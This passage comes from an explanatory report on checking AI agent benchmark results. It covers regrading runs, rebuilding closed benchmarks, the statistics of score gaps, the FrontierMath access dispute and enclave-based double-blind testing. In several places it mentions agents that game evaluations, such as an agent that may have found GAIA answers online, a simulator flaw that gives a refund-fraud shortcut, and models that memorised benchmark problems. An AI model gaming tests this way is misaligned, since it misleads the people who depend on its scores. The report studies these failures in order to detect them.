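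Screenshots are often what an owner would most want to withhold from a record, because they may show customers' names or internal documents. If the owner removes them, outsiders will probably miss some grading errors. Dong and colleagues looked only at runs marked as failures, so their results do not show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall, because some runs marked as passes may also have been graded wrongly.

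#### Testing individual passes

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, looked at passes. They put each one through four tests:

1. Does the benchmark's grader still pass the saved output when someone runs it again?
2. Did the agent compute or look up its answer, or did the answer appear without any source?
3. Does the agent's closing message match what happened?
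4. Does the result stay the same when the agent attempts the task five times?

On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) met all four conditions. The most common reason for rejecting a pass was that the agent failed the same task on at least one other attempt, which was true of 68 of the 180. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four. When five models each ran 50 of its tasks five times, 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model, moved between pass, partial credit and fail.

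These figures do not mean that most of the passes were undeserved, because the fourth test takes a pass away from an agent that solves a task in four runs out of five, just as the second takes one away from an agent that makes up its answer. The measure of stability also varies between sets of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave varying results on 25% of 87 tasks in one set, but on 46% of a 50-task subset in another.

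Sediqin and colleagues checked the second test by planting correct answers in runs that had previously looked clean. The test caught 36 of 38 planted answers that had no source, but only 2 of 45 that a program in the run had written out. Someone reading a run record can therefore mistake a guess for a calculated answer if the agent put the guess into a short program and ran it.

Outsiders who have only the logs cannot carry out most of this procedure. The first test requires the grader, the second requires the reference answers, and the fourth requires the environment. The owner of a closed benchmark could run all four tests and publish the number of passes that met each condition. These counts would be more informative than a score alone, although readers would still have to trust the owner to report them accurately.

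#### A closed agent with open records

Dastidar's paper on Leni is a useful example of what an owner can release. Dastidar is the chief executive of the company that makes Leni. The company keeps the weights of its specialist models, their training data and the agent's prompts private, but it has published records from its tests, including 803 runs on GAIA, and did not leave out the unfavorable ones.

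Dastidar regraded the stored runs and found a mistake in the company's own reporting. The company had previously announced a GAIA score of 77.6%, which passes the arithmetic check because it equals 128 of 165 questions, but the score mixed different selection rules. It used the best of three attempts on the easiest questions, a single attempt on the middle level, and results combined from more than one set of runs on the hardest level. Anyone with the records can recalculate the score using one rule throughout. Counting only the last completed attempt at each question gives 124 correct answers, or 75.2%, while counting the best attempt gives 83.0%.

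Dastidar also searched the runs for signs that Leni had found GAIA's answers, which are available online. Seven of the runs behind the 75.2% contained links to pages with GAIA material, and all seven had produced correct answers. Most such links appeared only in lists of search results, so Leni may not have used them. If all seven counted as failures, the score would be 70.9%.

Even with this release, outsiders cannot run Leni, and they have to trust that the company kept GAIA questions out of the training data. GAIA's questions are already public, so the company could publish these records more easily than the owner of a closed benchmark could.

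### Errors that pass every check

A company could invent results that pass all of these checks. It could easily make up pass-or-fail results for 200 tasks with a whole number of successes, a believable overlap between two agents and a sensible amount of variation between runs. Full logs are harder to fake, but a language model could write them. The company could also mislabel genuine logs, for instance by attributing a stronger model's results to a weaker one.

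Selective release is easier and requires no falsified records. If a company runs its benchmark five times and publishes complete logs of the best run, every log is real and every recount gives the published score. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards do not prevent this. A company that releases only some of the logs can be even more selective. Agent A passed 124 tasks, so the company could publish logs of 40 flawless passes and withhold the doubtful ones. A sample is much better evidence if the company can prove that it chose the logs at random.

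Flaws in an unseen grader can also go undetected by every check, even when the company is honest. If the grader passed 14 useless outputs from agent A, a recount would still give 124, and running the same grader again would pass them again. More runs would make the score more precise but not more accurate.

To catch such a flaw, someone has to read the task, look at the agent's work and judge it independently, as Zhong and colleagues did for *EnterpriseClawBench*. Outsiders could not have done the same, because the company keeps the necessary requests and documents confidential.

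## Rebuilding a closed benchmark from its recipe

Trying to rebuild a benchmark from its recipe might expose a bad grader, which a recount cannot do. The builders have to write tasks, make a grader and watch agents attempt the tasks, so they will probably find missing steps and rules that don't work. Suppose a second company follows the recipe for the 200 office tasks. It writes 150 tasks based on its own documents and runs the same two agents once on each task. Agent A passes 72 (48%) and agent B passes 63 (42%).

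In the original, A scored 62% and B scored 55%. A's score has fallen by 14 points, but its lead has hardly changed, from seven points to six. The fall does not refute the original result, nor does the similar lead confirm it.

### Why scores can fall while rankings hold

A simple model divides a score into four parts:

score = agent ability + environment difficulty + agent-by-environment interaction + noise

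Ability is how good the agent is at this kind of work in general. Difficulty is the number of points an environment adds to or subtracts from every agent's score, so a hard environment has a negative value. The interaction covers whatever helps or hurts one agent more than others in a particular environment, such as a harness that handles one company's file formats badly. Noise is luck in the run and in the choice of tasks.

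Subtracting B's score from A's on the same benchmark gives the score gap:

gap = difference in ability + difference in interaction + noise

Difficulty doesn't affect the gap between the two agents' scores, because both faced the same environment. If the second company's tasks are 14 points harder for everyone, both scores fall by 14 points. But the interaction between agent and environment does affect the gap. When Cursor removed shortcuts from SWE-Bench Pro, both models' scores fell, but one fell further and the gap grew by 6.6 points.

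Rankings often stay the same even when scores change. A change that shifts or stretches every score in the same way, for example, cannot alter the order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that rankings held up better than scores on eight agent benchmarks when it used a subset of each benchmark's tasks to predict results on the full set. However, selecting existing tasks changes a benchmark less than writing new ones does.

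### Rebuilding ImageNet

The best-documented rebuild is of ImageNet, which tests whether a model can identify what a photograph shows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues wanted to know whether years of tuning models against the same images had inflated their scores. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period. They gave crowd workers instructions based on the original ones, chose 10,000 images, and ran existing models on them.

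Scores fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The original leader dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third, while AlexNet, an early neural network, ranked 64th both times. A straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 80% on the original would therefore get about 69% on the new images, and one that scored 70% would get about 58%.

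Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall. Sampling error, about one point with 10,000 images, was too small to explain it. If tuning against the old images had inflated the scores, later models should have lost the most, since their developers had more chances to tune them. Instead, the better models lost slightly less. That left the possibility that the new images were harder. The researchers could not rule out an inflation that was the same for every model.

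They also showed how easily a rebuild can become harder or easier. They recorded each candidate image's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that the image showed the object, and then built three test sets from the same candidates.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
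| Take images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labeled photographs from the same source, and a loosely worded recipe would have allowed any of them. Scores differed by about 14 points depending on the rule used, as much as A's score fell in the invented rebuild.

#### A bias in the matching

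The matched set should have been about as easy as the original, which had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matched set was harder because of how the matching worked. Each image's selection frequency was a noisy estimate because it came from only about ten workers.

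They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and looks for fair coins that match the rigged ones. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times, but they will still land tails about half the time after that. Similarly, the new pool from Flickr probably contained more doubtful images than ImageNet did, and some of them got high frequencies by luck.

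Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers. The original images averaged 85.2% and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (plus or minus 0.09), so the corrected results no longer show that better models lost less.

A company that rebuilds an agent benchmark can easily make the same mistake. Suppose it has 300 candidate tasks and agent A has a 40% chance of passing each one. In a trial run, A passes 120 and fails 180. To match the original score of 62%, the company keeps 93 of the passes and 57 of the failures. On the next run, A will pass about 40% of these 150 tasks, not 62%, because its earlier passes were luck. The company can avoid being misled by measuring difficulty again with new runs after it chooses the tasks.

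#### When difficulty does not cancel

Recht and colleagues offer a model of how a harder test can lower every score but keep the order. Each model has a skill s, and the images have difficulties that follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The model's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. They present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

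For agents, the formula shows where the simpler model fails. If the tasks get harder on average but the spread of their difficulty stays the same, B's score falls from 55% to 41% when A's falls from 62% to 48%, and the gap is still seven points. When A's score falls to 10%, B's falls to 7%, and the gap shrinks to three points. Changes in difficulty have little effect on the gap in the middle of the scale but distort it near the ends, so a rebuild that almost every agent fails cannot test a score gap.

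### A rebuild in which some models fell and others did not

Unlike the rebuild of ImageNet, a later rebuild of a mathematics benchmark affected some models much more than others. OpenAI released the original benchmark, GSM8k, in 2021 as a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) suspected that models had seen these problems in training. Their company, Scale AI, had people write new problems of the same kind without help from language models.

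The annotators saw three GSM8k problems with a given number of steps and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The team removed another 170 so that answer sizes would match those in GSM8k, and called the final set of 1,205 problems GSM1k.

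Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two sets without relying on the models under suspicion. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets. GSM1k was therefore no harder than GSM8k, and perhaps slightly easier.

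Some models still scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Models in the Phi and Mistral families usually did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Difficulty cannot explain a drop that affects only some models, so this was an interaction between model and benchmark. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text also tended to have larger drops (r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But memorization did not account for all of their ability, since Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

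GSM1k was itself a closed benchmark at first. Zhang and colleagues withheld the problems to keep them out of training data, but promised to release them by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. They also set aside some finished problems that they never sent to any model provider, in case the others leaked.

### How to carry out a rebuild

#### Deciding what would count as agreement

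Before it has any scores, a team should decide which agents it will run, how many tasks it will write, which tasks it may exclude and which comparison matters most, because afterwards it can find a reason to call almost any result a match. The second company could adopt the rule that the rebuild supports A's lead if the 95% interval for the new gap is entirely above zero, contradicts it if the interval is entirely below zero, and leaves the question open otherwise.

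The people who write the tasks should also not be able to adjust them until the scores look right. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), an AI agent builds a 50-task substitute for an existing benchmark using the scores and run records of some models. As a safeguard, the scores of other models stay hidden from the agent, so they can be used to test whether the substitute works for models it was not fitted to. The second company could similarly let its task writers try out tasks with one agent, and run A and B only after the tasks are final.

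#### Writing the tasks

The team should follow the recipe and list every detail it had to guess, because each guess could explain a mismatch. Even the amount of detail in a request can affect scores. In one group of tasks in *Argo-Bench*, models must decide where a food delivery company should cut $9.6 million from its courier bonuses. The average score across 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100 when the request also included the purpose of the bonuses and the fact that the company had randomly withheld some of them.

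The extra detail helped some models more than others. Without it, GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99 at the same effort level. With it, Astra scored 74.9. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that slightly fuller instructions in a rebuild could greatly narrow a large gap between models.

Someone also has to check that the tasks work. Dong and colleagues found broken tasks, some of which sent the agent to defunct search engines or to pages where visitors had to prove they were human. They recommend solving a varied sample of tasks in the finished environment before release, and giving the tasks, environment and grader a shared version number to keep them consistent with each other.

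#### Testing the grader

Before running any agents, the team should test the grader on work of known quality: a correct solution, a correct solution in an unusual format, a plausible wrong answer and an empty folder. After the runs, people should grade a sample of each agent's work without knowing which agent produced it, to check that the grader does not favor one of them.

Small settings in a grader can change scores a lot. Argo-Bench graded 47 agents' forecasts of courier pay twice, using a different reference forecast to set the scale each time. The average grade fell from 84.7 to 6.0, even though the agents' forecasts and the actual outcome stayed the same. An outsider who followed the recipe but chose a different reference could give equally good work a very different score.

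#### Running the agents

Running the original agents in their original harnesses gives the most direct comparison. If their owners have withdrawn them, testing newer agents can still show whether the method separates strong agents from weak ones, but not whether the original gap recurs.

The team should run each agent more than once if it can afford to. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software faster, ran eight agents on every task in three rounds. Each agent's total score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points across the rounds, although the benchmark had not changed. The top two agents and the bottom one kept their ranks in every round, but some of the agents in between swapped places.

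A rebuild is also more informative if it includes agents that are far apart in ability, because the original order of close rivals may not have been reliable. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no statistically significant difference within any pair. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that neighboring agents in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests. A rebuild that reversed the order of two such agents would not contradict anything the original had established.

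### How many tasks a rebuild needs

The team should compare gaps before it compares scores, because gaps are less sensitive to difficulty. They also need more tasks than most people expect. For two agents with pass rates p₁ and p₂ and a true gap of δ, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

if their results are independent. With the original pass rates of 0.62 and 0.55, this is 7.84 × 0.483 / 0.0049, or about 770 tasks.

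Pairing the results by task reduces the number. If d is the share of tasks that one agent passes and the other fails, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

In the original, the agents had different results on 38 of the 200 tasks, so d is 0.19 and about 300 tasks are needed. The second company wrote half that many, so even with paired results it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true seven-point lead.

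Its results now look like this:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| A's score, original minus rebuild | 14 points | ±10 |
| A's lead in the rebuild, from the two totals | 6 points | ±11 |
| A's lead in the rebuild, paired at the same rate of disagreement | 6 points | ±7 |
| A's lead, original minus rebuild, both paired | 1 point | ±9 |

The 14-point fall is too large to be chance, but it does not refute the original score, because harder tasks could explain all of it. B's 13-point fall is consistent with that explanation. The six-point lead does not confirm the original lead, because its interval includes zero with or without pairing. The question remains unresolved under the company's own rule.

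A rebuild that finds no clear lead, as in the last row, does not show that the original lead has disappeared. Showing that would require comparing the two gaps, and the original gap has a margin of error too. With 200 tasks in the original, even a rebuild of unlimited size would have at most about a 63% chance of detecting that a seven-point lead had vanished. An owner who runs too few tasks therefore limits what anyone else can later find out.

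### How often a written method is enough

This assumes that other people can follow the recipe. Social science provides a good test of how often they can follow a written method. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) chose 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had reproduced with the original code. They gave AI agents the original data, a summary of each paper's methods and empty copies of its tables. The agents had to write their own analysis to fill in the tables, without seeing the paper, its code or its results.

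On average, the agents produced 82% of the regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another. Depending on the agent, 78% to 91% of the coefficients it produced had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The best agent got more than 80% of its coefficients within the original's 95% margin of error. Even the best agents closely matched only a little over a fifth of whole tables, meaning that the average difference per cell was 2% or less.

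The agents could therefore usually recover the direction of a result from a written method, often its approximate size, but seldom a whole table. Their conditions were more favorable than those of a benchmark rebuild, because they had the original data and the papers' results were known to be reproducible.

To find out what had gone wrong, Kohler and colleagues had another agent compare the new code with the original wherever the results differed. The most common cause was a paper that left out or misdescribed a step. One paper did not explain how its data labeled political parties. One agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly assumed 200 and got closer to the published table. Another paper did not specify which of several versions of a statistic it had used, and an agent that relied on its software's default got the wrong one.

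Stronger agents had fewer failures of this kind because they guessed better from the same incomplete descriptions. GPT-5.4 had both the best and the worst rate of matching signs, 91% in one harness and 78% in another, and it used far more tokens in the first. A successful rebuild can therefore depend as much on the skill of the people who filled the gaps as on the quality of the recipe, which is another reason to publish the list of guesses.

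When two of the agents redid 20 of the papers, the overall grades for most tables stayed about the same, but around half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs.

An owner can test a recipe this way before publishing it. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a benchmark based on decisions of Germany's constitutional court, gave an agent the raw annotation files and the written procedure for building the dataset, but not the code or the finished dataset. The agent reproduced all 2,200 records exactly. This test works for mechanical steps such as filtering and splitting data, which have one correct result. It does not work for writing office tasks, because two teams following the same instructions will always write different ones. The owner of a closed benchmark could still test the mechanical parts of its recipe in private and publish the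 result.

### What rebuilt agent benchmarks have found

Rebuilds of agent benchmarks are recent, and most come from teams that had access to the original. The closest agreement is in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which compares its benchmark's public tasks with a held-out set. Across 25 ranked entries, scores on the two sets differed by an average of 2.7 points. The rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.87, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so about 20 of the 300 possible pairs were in opposite order on the two sets. Outsiders with only the recipe would probably not do as well, since they would lack the original team's habits and unwritten rules.

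A rebuilt benchmark can be easier than the original if its tasks come from different source material. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, has a second set of tasks drawn from papers published in a format designed for reproduction. These tasks seemed slightly easier, perhaps because the papers came with steps their authors had already organized. The difference is uncertain because the second set was small enough that scores could vary by about 5% between runs.

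The largest drop in scores is in coding. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) builds tasks like those in SWE-bench from newer problem reports. An agent that scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified scored less than half of that on the new tasks in the same setup. The paper suggests that agents may have become too closely fitted to the original benchmark. But the tasks in SWE-bench Verified may also be easier, because people selected them for clarity. One agent's results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

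The developers also compared results within the new benchmark. The best agent solved 22.96% of tasks from software projects that had appeared in SWE-bench and 18.89% of tasks from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. This comparison is better because the same procedure produced both groups of tasks. However, the benchmark has 216 tasks from the SWE-bench projects and 1,103 from the others, so the four-point difference has a margin of error of about six points. Neither percentage matches a whole number of tasks out of those totals, so the scores may come from a smaller subset, which would widen the margin.

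*SWE-rebench* (2025) suggests how an interaction could arise even if no tasks had leaked. Agent developers often build and adjust their harnesses on SWE-bench tasks, so a harness can become tailored to that benchmark. SWE-rebench collects new tasks automatically, and its first benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 software projects. Its developers run a private leaderboard to standardize testing. If an agent does much worse there than on SWE-bench while its rivals do not, its harness is one of the first things to check.

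### Sibling environments and Argo-Bench

An owner who has a generator can make a sibling environment with much less work than a rebuild would take, and Argo-Bench shows what such an environment can offer. TextQL, the company that developed it, simulated a year of food delivery in New York City, with 81 million orders, and used 34 public datasets and reports to make details such as travel times and courier pay realistic. Agents see the results through a company database with 235 tables. They must take actions such as closing fraudulent accounts, and the grader scores the consequences using facts that the database leaves out, such as which couriers really stole orders.

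The developers released one of their two simulated worlds, the 210 tasks, a reference agent and its tools, but not the simulator or the graders. An outsider can therefore run an agent on the public world but has to send the results to the developers, who grade them when they can. The developers say this reproduces "the paper's procedure on a sibling world rather than its exact numbers".

The paper reports scores only from the private world, so readers cannot tell how closely scores in the two worlds agree. The worlds share the same rules and are almost the same size, with 7.54 billion rows in the public one and 7.49 billion in the private one. Their difficulty is probably similar, but a direct comparison would be better evidence. At the paper's average costs, running the four leading models once on all 210 tasks would cost only about $3,000, including database charges.

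The paper's margins of error indicate which results should carry over to the public world. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59.5 points and Kimi K3 averaged 28.4, so Opus should easily beat Kimi in either world. Opus's 7.7-point lead over GPT-6 Astra has an interval of 1.4 to 13.7, so it could be much larger or smaller in the public world. Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 0.1 points apart, so either could come out ahead.

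Agreement between sibling worlds would still not show that the simulator is sound, because both worlds share its flaws. In one group of tasks, agents look for restaurants whose regular customers make false refund claims. Ordinary refunds for missing items charge the restaurant 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the price. The simulator gave other percentages to the refunds it planted, so an agent can find all 98 planted restaurants by searching for those. It then has to work out which ones are guilty, since most are innocent lookalikes. The developers found and disclosed this flaw. The public world presumably has it too, so an agent that used the shortcut could do equally well in both worlds and fail on a real company's records.

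### How to read a match or a mismatch

| Result of the rebuild | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and gaps both match | The method works with other material, though the scores may match by coincidence | Whether both graders share a fault |
| All scores move by similar amounts and the gaps hold | The new tasks are harder or easier | How long people take on both sets, if the owner will say |
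| One agent falls much further than the others | It had seen the original tasks, its harness suits the original, or one of the graders treats it differently | The agent's run records, a different harness and a sample graded by people |
| Close rivals swap places | Noise | The margin of error on the original gap |
| Agents that were far apart swap places | A serious fault in one of the benchmarks, or a strong interaction | Individual tasks, starting with those on which the agents differ most |
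| Nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails | Broken tasks, a faulty grader or the wrong level of difficulty | Whether reference solutions pass and empty ones fail |

A rebuilt benchmark score that matches the original deserves as much suspicion as one that doesn't. The earlier Bayesian calculation showed that a match supports the method much more than it supports the original score. A rebuild can reveal that an agent has memorized the original tasks, but it can't reveal that the developer trained the agent on the recipe, because that training would help just as much on any faithful rebuild.

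A mismatch is most informative when the team can trace it to a cause. For instance, if the second company had found that A lost most of its points on spreadsheet tasks, it could have run A in another harness to see whether its score on them improved. It could then have asked the original owner whether the original benchmark included many spreadsheet tasks, which the owner could have answered without releasing any tasks.

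The second company needs more tasks. It could write another 150 to reach the 300 the calculation called for, but it should first commit to publishing the combined result. If it kept adding tasks only until A's lead looked convincing, it would be more likely to confirm a lead that did not exist.

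## Letting outsiders run or inspect a closed benchmark

A rebuild uses new tasks, so it cannot settle whether an agent earned its score on the original ones. The owner can provide better evidence without publishing the benchmark, by letting someone else run it or look at part of it. The table compares ways the company with 200 office tasks could do this.

| Arrangement | What it can establish | Whom readers have to trust | Main cost |
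|---|---|---|---|
| Testing service: the owner runs other people's agents on the hidden tasks | Those agents' scores under the same conditions | The owner, and developers who may see the tasks | Staff and computing for each submission |
| Independent evaluator: an outsider gets the tasks, environment and grader | The score, and whether the tasks and grades are sound | The evaluator, whoever pays it | Fees, contracts and expert time |
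| Double-blind run: the tasks and the model meet on sealed hardware | That agreed software produced the result and neither side saw the other's secrets | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the people who checked the software | Legal work and code review on both sides |
| Random spot check: a public random number picks tasks for the owner to reveal | That the owner did not choose which tasks to show | At least one registration server, and the reviewers | The revealed tasks, which are no longer secret |
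| Sealed scores: a judge commits to each score before learning whose work it graded | That nobody changed the score afterwards | Whoever kept the judge from knowing | A shared public record |

### Sending agents to the owner

In a testing service, developers submit agents and the benchmark's owner runs them on the hidden tasks. Every agent faces the same conditions, and the agents' developers never handle the answer key. Surge AI wants laboratories to test models on Riemann-Bench this way, and Argo-Bench's creators keep a private world for scoring.

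A service is most convincing when its owner has no stake in the scores. For example, in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the US standards agency NIST tests models that developers volunteer, using unseen data in an environment closed to outsiders.

The invented company published the 62% itself, so a second 62% from its own service would add little evidence. But outsiders could use the service to test the benchmark. They could submit an agent that does nothing, and if it passed dozens of tasks, as a do-nothing agent did on τ-bench, they would know something was wrong without seeing the tasks. They could also submit agent A under another name, and if it scored 50%, the company would have to explain the difference.

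A testing service can still expose its tasks to developers whose models run on their own servers, as Riemann-Bench does. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate a screen, allows its private set to be run on a model only if the provider guarantees either not to keep the data or to restrict its use. For each test, its developers fix the versions of the data, code, prompts and judge, and record the submission time, the retries and the reasons for any failures. They release only total scores. These records would help an auditor, but the evaluator cannot check whether the provider keeps its guarantee.

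A service can also have faults of its own. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reviews a competition that scored agents on hidden tasks. The organizers kept the answers secret, ran the agents and evaluator in separate containers, and fully met six of the ten points on a later checklist for agent benchmarks. However, part of their scoring formula was sensitive to scale. Their conclusions about the hidden phase also rest on spreadsheets of best submissions, which they had to standardize by hand. Best scores tend to be too high, for the reasons given earlier.

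### Giving an independent evaluator access

An evaluator with the tasks, environment and grader can catch grading errors that checks on published numbers miss. But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone does not make the results useful. For instance, an evaluator who runs each agent once may learn little from an individual pass, because many results changed when Sediqin and colleagues repeated the runs.

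Full reruns are expensive, so an evaluator might rerun only some submissions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rerunning 2% of them, covering every submitting organization at least once per cycle. Both rules can hold only if organizations submit an average of at least 50 results each. The framework flags a result if the rerun falls outside the reported confidence interval. For agent A that interval is about 6.7 points either side of 62%, so a five-point overstatement would probably not be flagged.

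Independent runs sometimes support what developers report. Epoch AI compared its scores for leading models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with those the developers had published, and found no significant differences. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI got 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The comparison would have revealed a large exaggeration, but not one of two or three points.

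### The FrontierMath dispute

An evaluator can be a separate organization and still depend on the company whose model it tests. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, announced in November 2024, is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all private, that models attempt with a Python tool. The paper *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of the six models tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25%.

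OpenAI paid for the benchmark and commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the problems and could see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only after the benchmark's launch. When it first disclosed that involvement, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known about the arrangement.

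A paid evaluator may be reluctant to publish results its client dislikes. Separately, a developer with the answers could train on them or use them to choose the best version of its model. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* criticized OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI. In its reply, Epoch AI described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the material for training. An agreement limited to training would still let a developer use the problems to choose between versions of its model.

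The published evidence does not show that OpenAI misused its access. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 and got about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. Both this score and OpenAI's higher one could be right. OpenAI said it got its figure with "aggressive" computing settings, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had also used a newer set of problems and probably a different setup. Its test was still useful because it measured the model that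 customers could use.

#### What a holdout can detect

The holdout set contains 50 randomly chosen problems whose solutions OpenAI does not get. OpenAI can still see the problem statements, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them, though that would take much more effort than reading an answer key.

A holdout this small can reveal only a large advantage from seeing the solutions. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, the difference between its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 would have a margin of error of about 13 points. An advantage of several points could therefore go undetected.

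Epoch AI used a stricter holdout for Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, five of them from the withheld set. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

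#### Errors that the reviewers missed

Independent experts had also reviewed the problems, and they missed many errors. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the version released that June addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The 2024 and 2026 reviews may have counted different things as errors, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

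Epoch AI's *Funders* page now commits it to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The page lists the 2026 audit of FrontierMath among Epoch AI's engagements with OpenAI, so OpenAI, which owns the benchmark, was also involved in paying for the search for errors. Because this is disclosed, readers can at least take it into account.

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, reduces the advantage of privileged access. It uses published problems that nobody had solved when it launched, so there was no answer key to leak. A program checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI charges for access to the program but promises to offer it on uniform terms and never exclusively. This design suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, which excludes most office work.

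### Double-blind evaluation

An independent evaluator still exposes its tasks to the developer if it tests a model through the developer's servers. Running the model on its own computers would avoid this, but developers rarely hand over a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the tasks secret from the developer and the weights secret from the evaluator.

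The method relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory. Even the company that operates the computer cannot read the contents. A test takes six steps:

1. **Setup.** The model's owner and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
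2. **Measurement.** As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
3. **Attestation.** The machine produces a signed report of the fingerprints, using a key that traces back to secrets built into the chip. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. It also supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can reuse an old report.
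4. **Upload.** The owner sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tasks, both over encrypted connections. Each also submits the code it wants to run.
5. **Approval.** The code runs only after both parties approve it. Either party can hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. **Output.** The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, normally total scores. It then shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

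A fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which software it represents. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same fingerprint. But the chip's lowest-level software is secret, so both parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that it will not work with the cloud provider to break the protection.

#### The Gemini pilot

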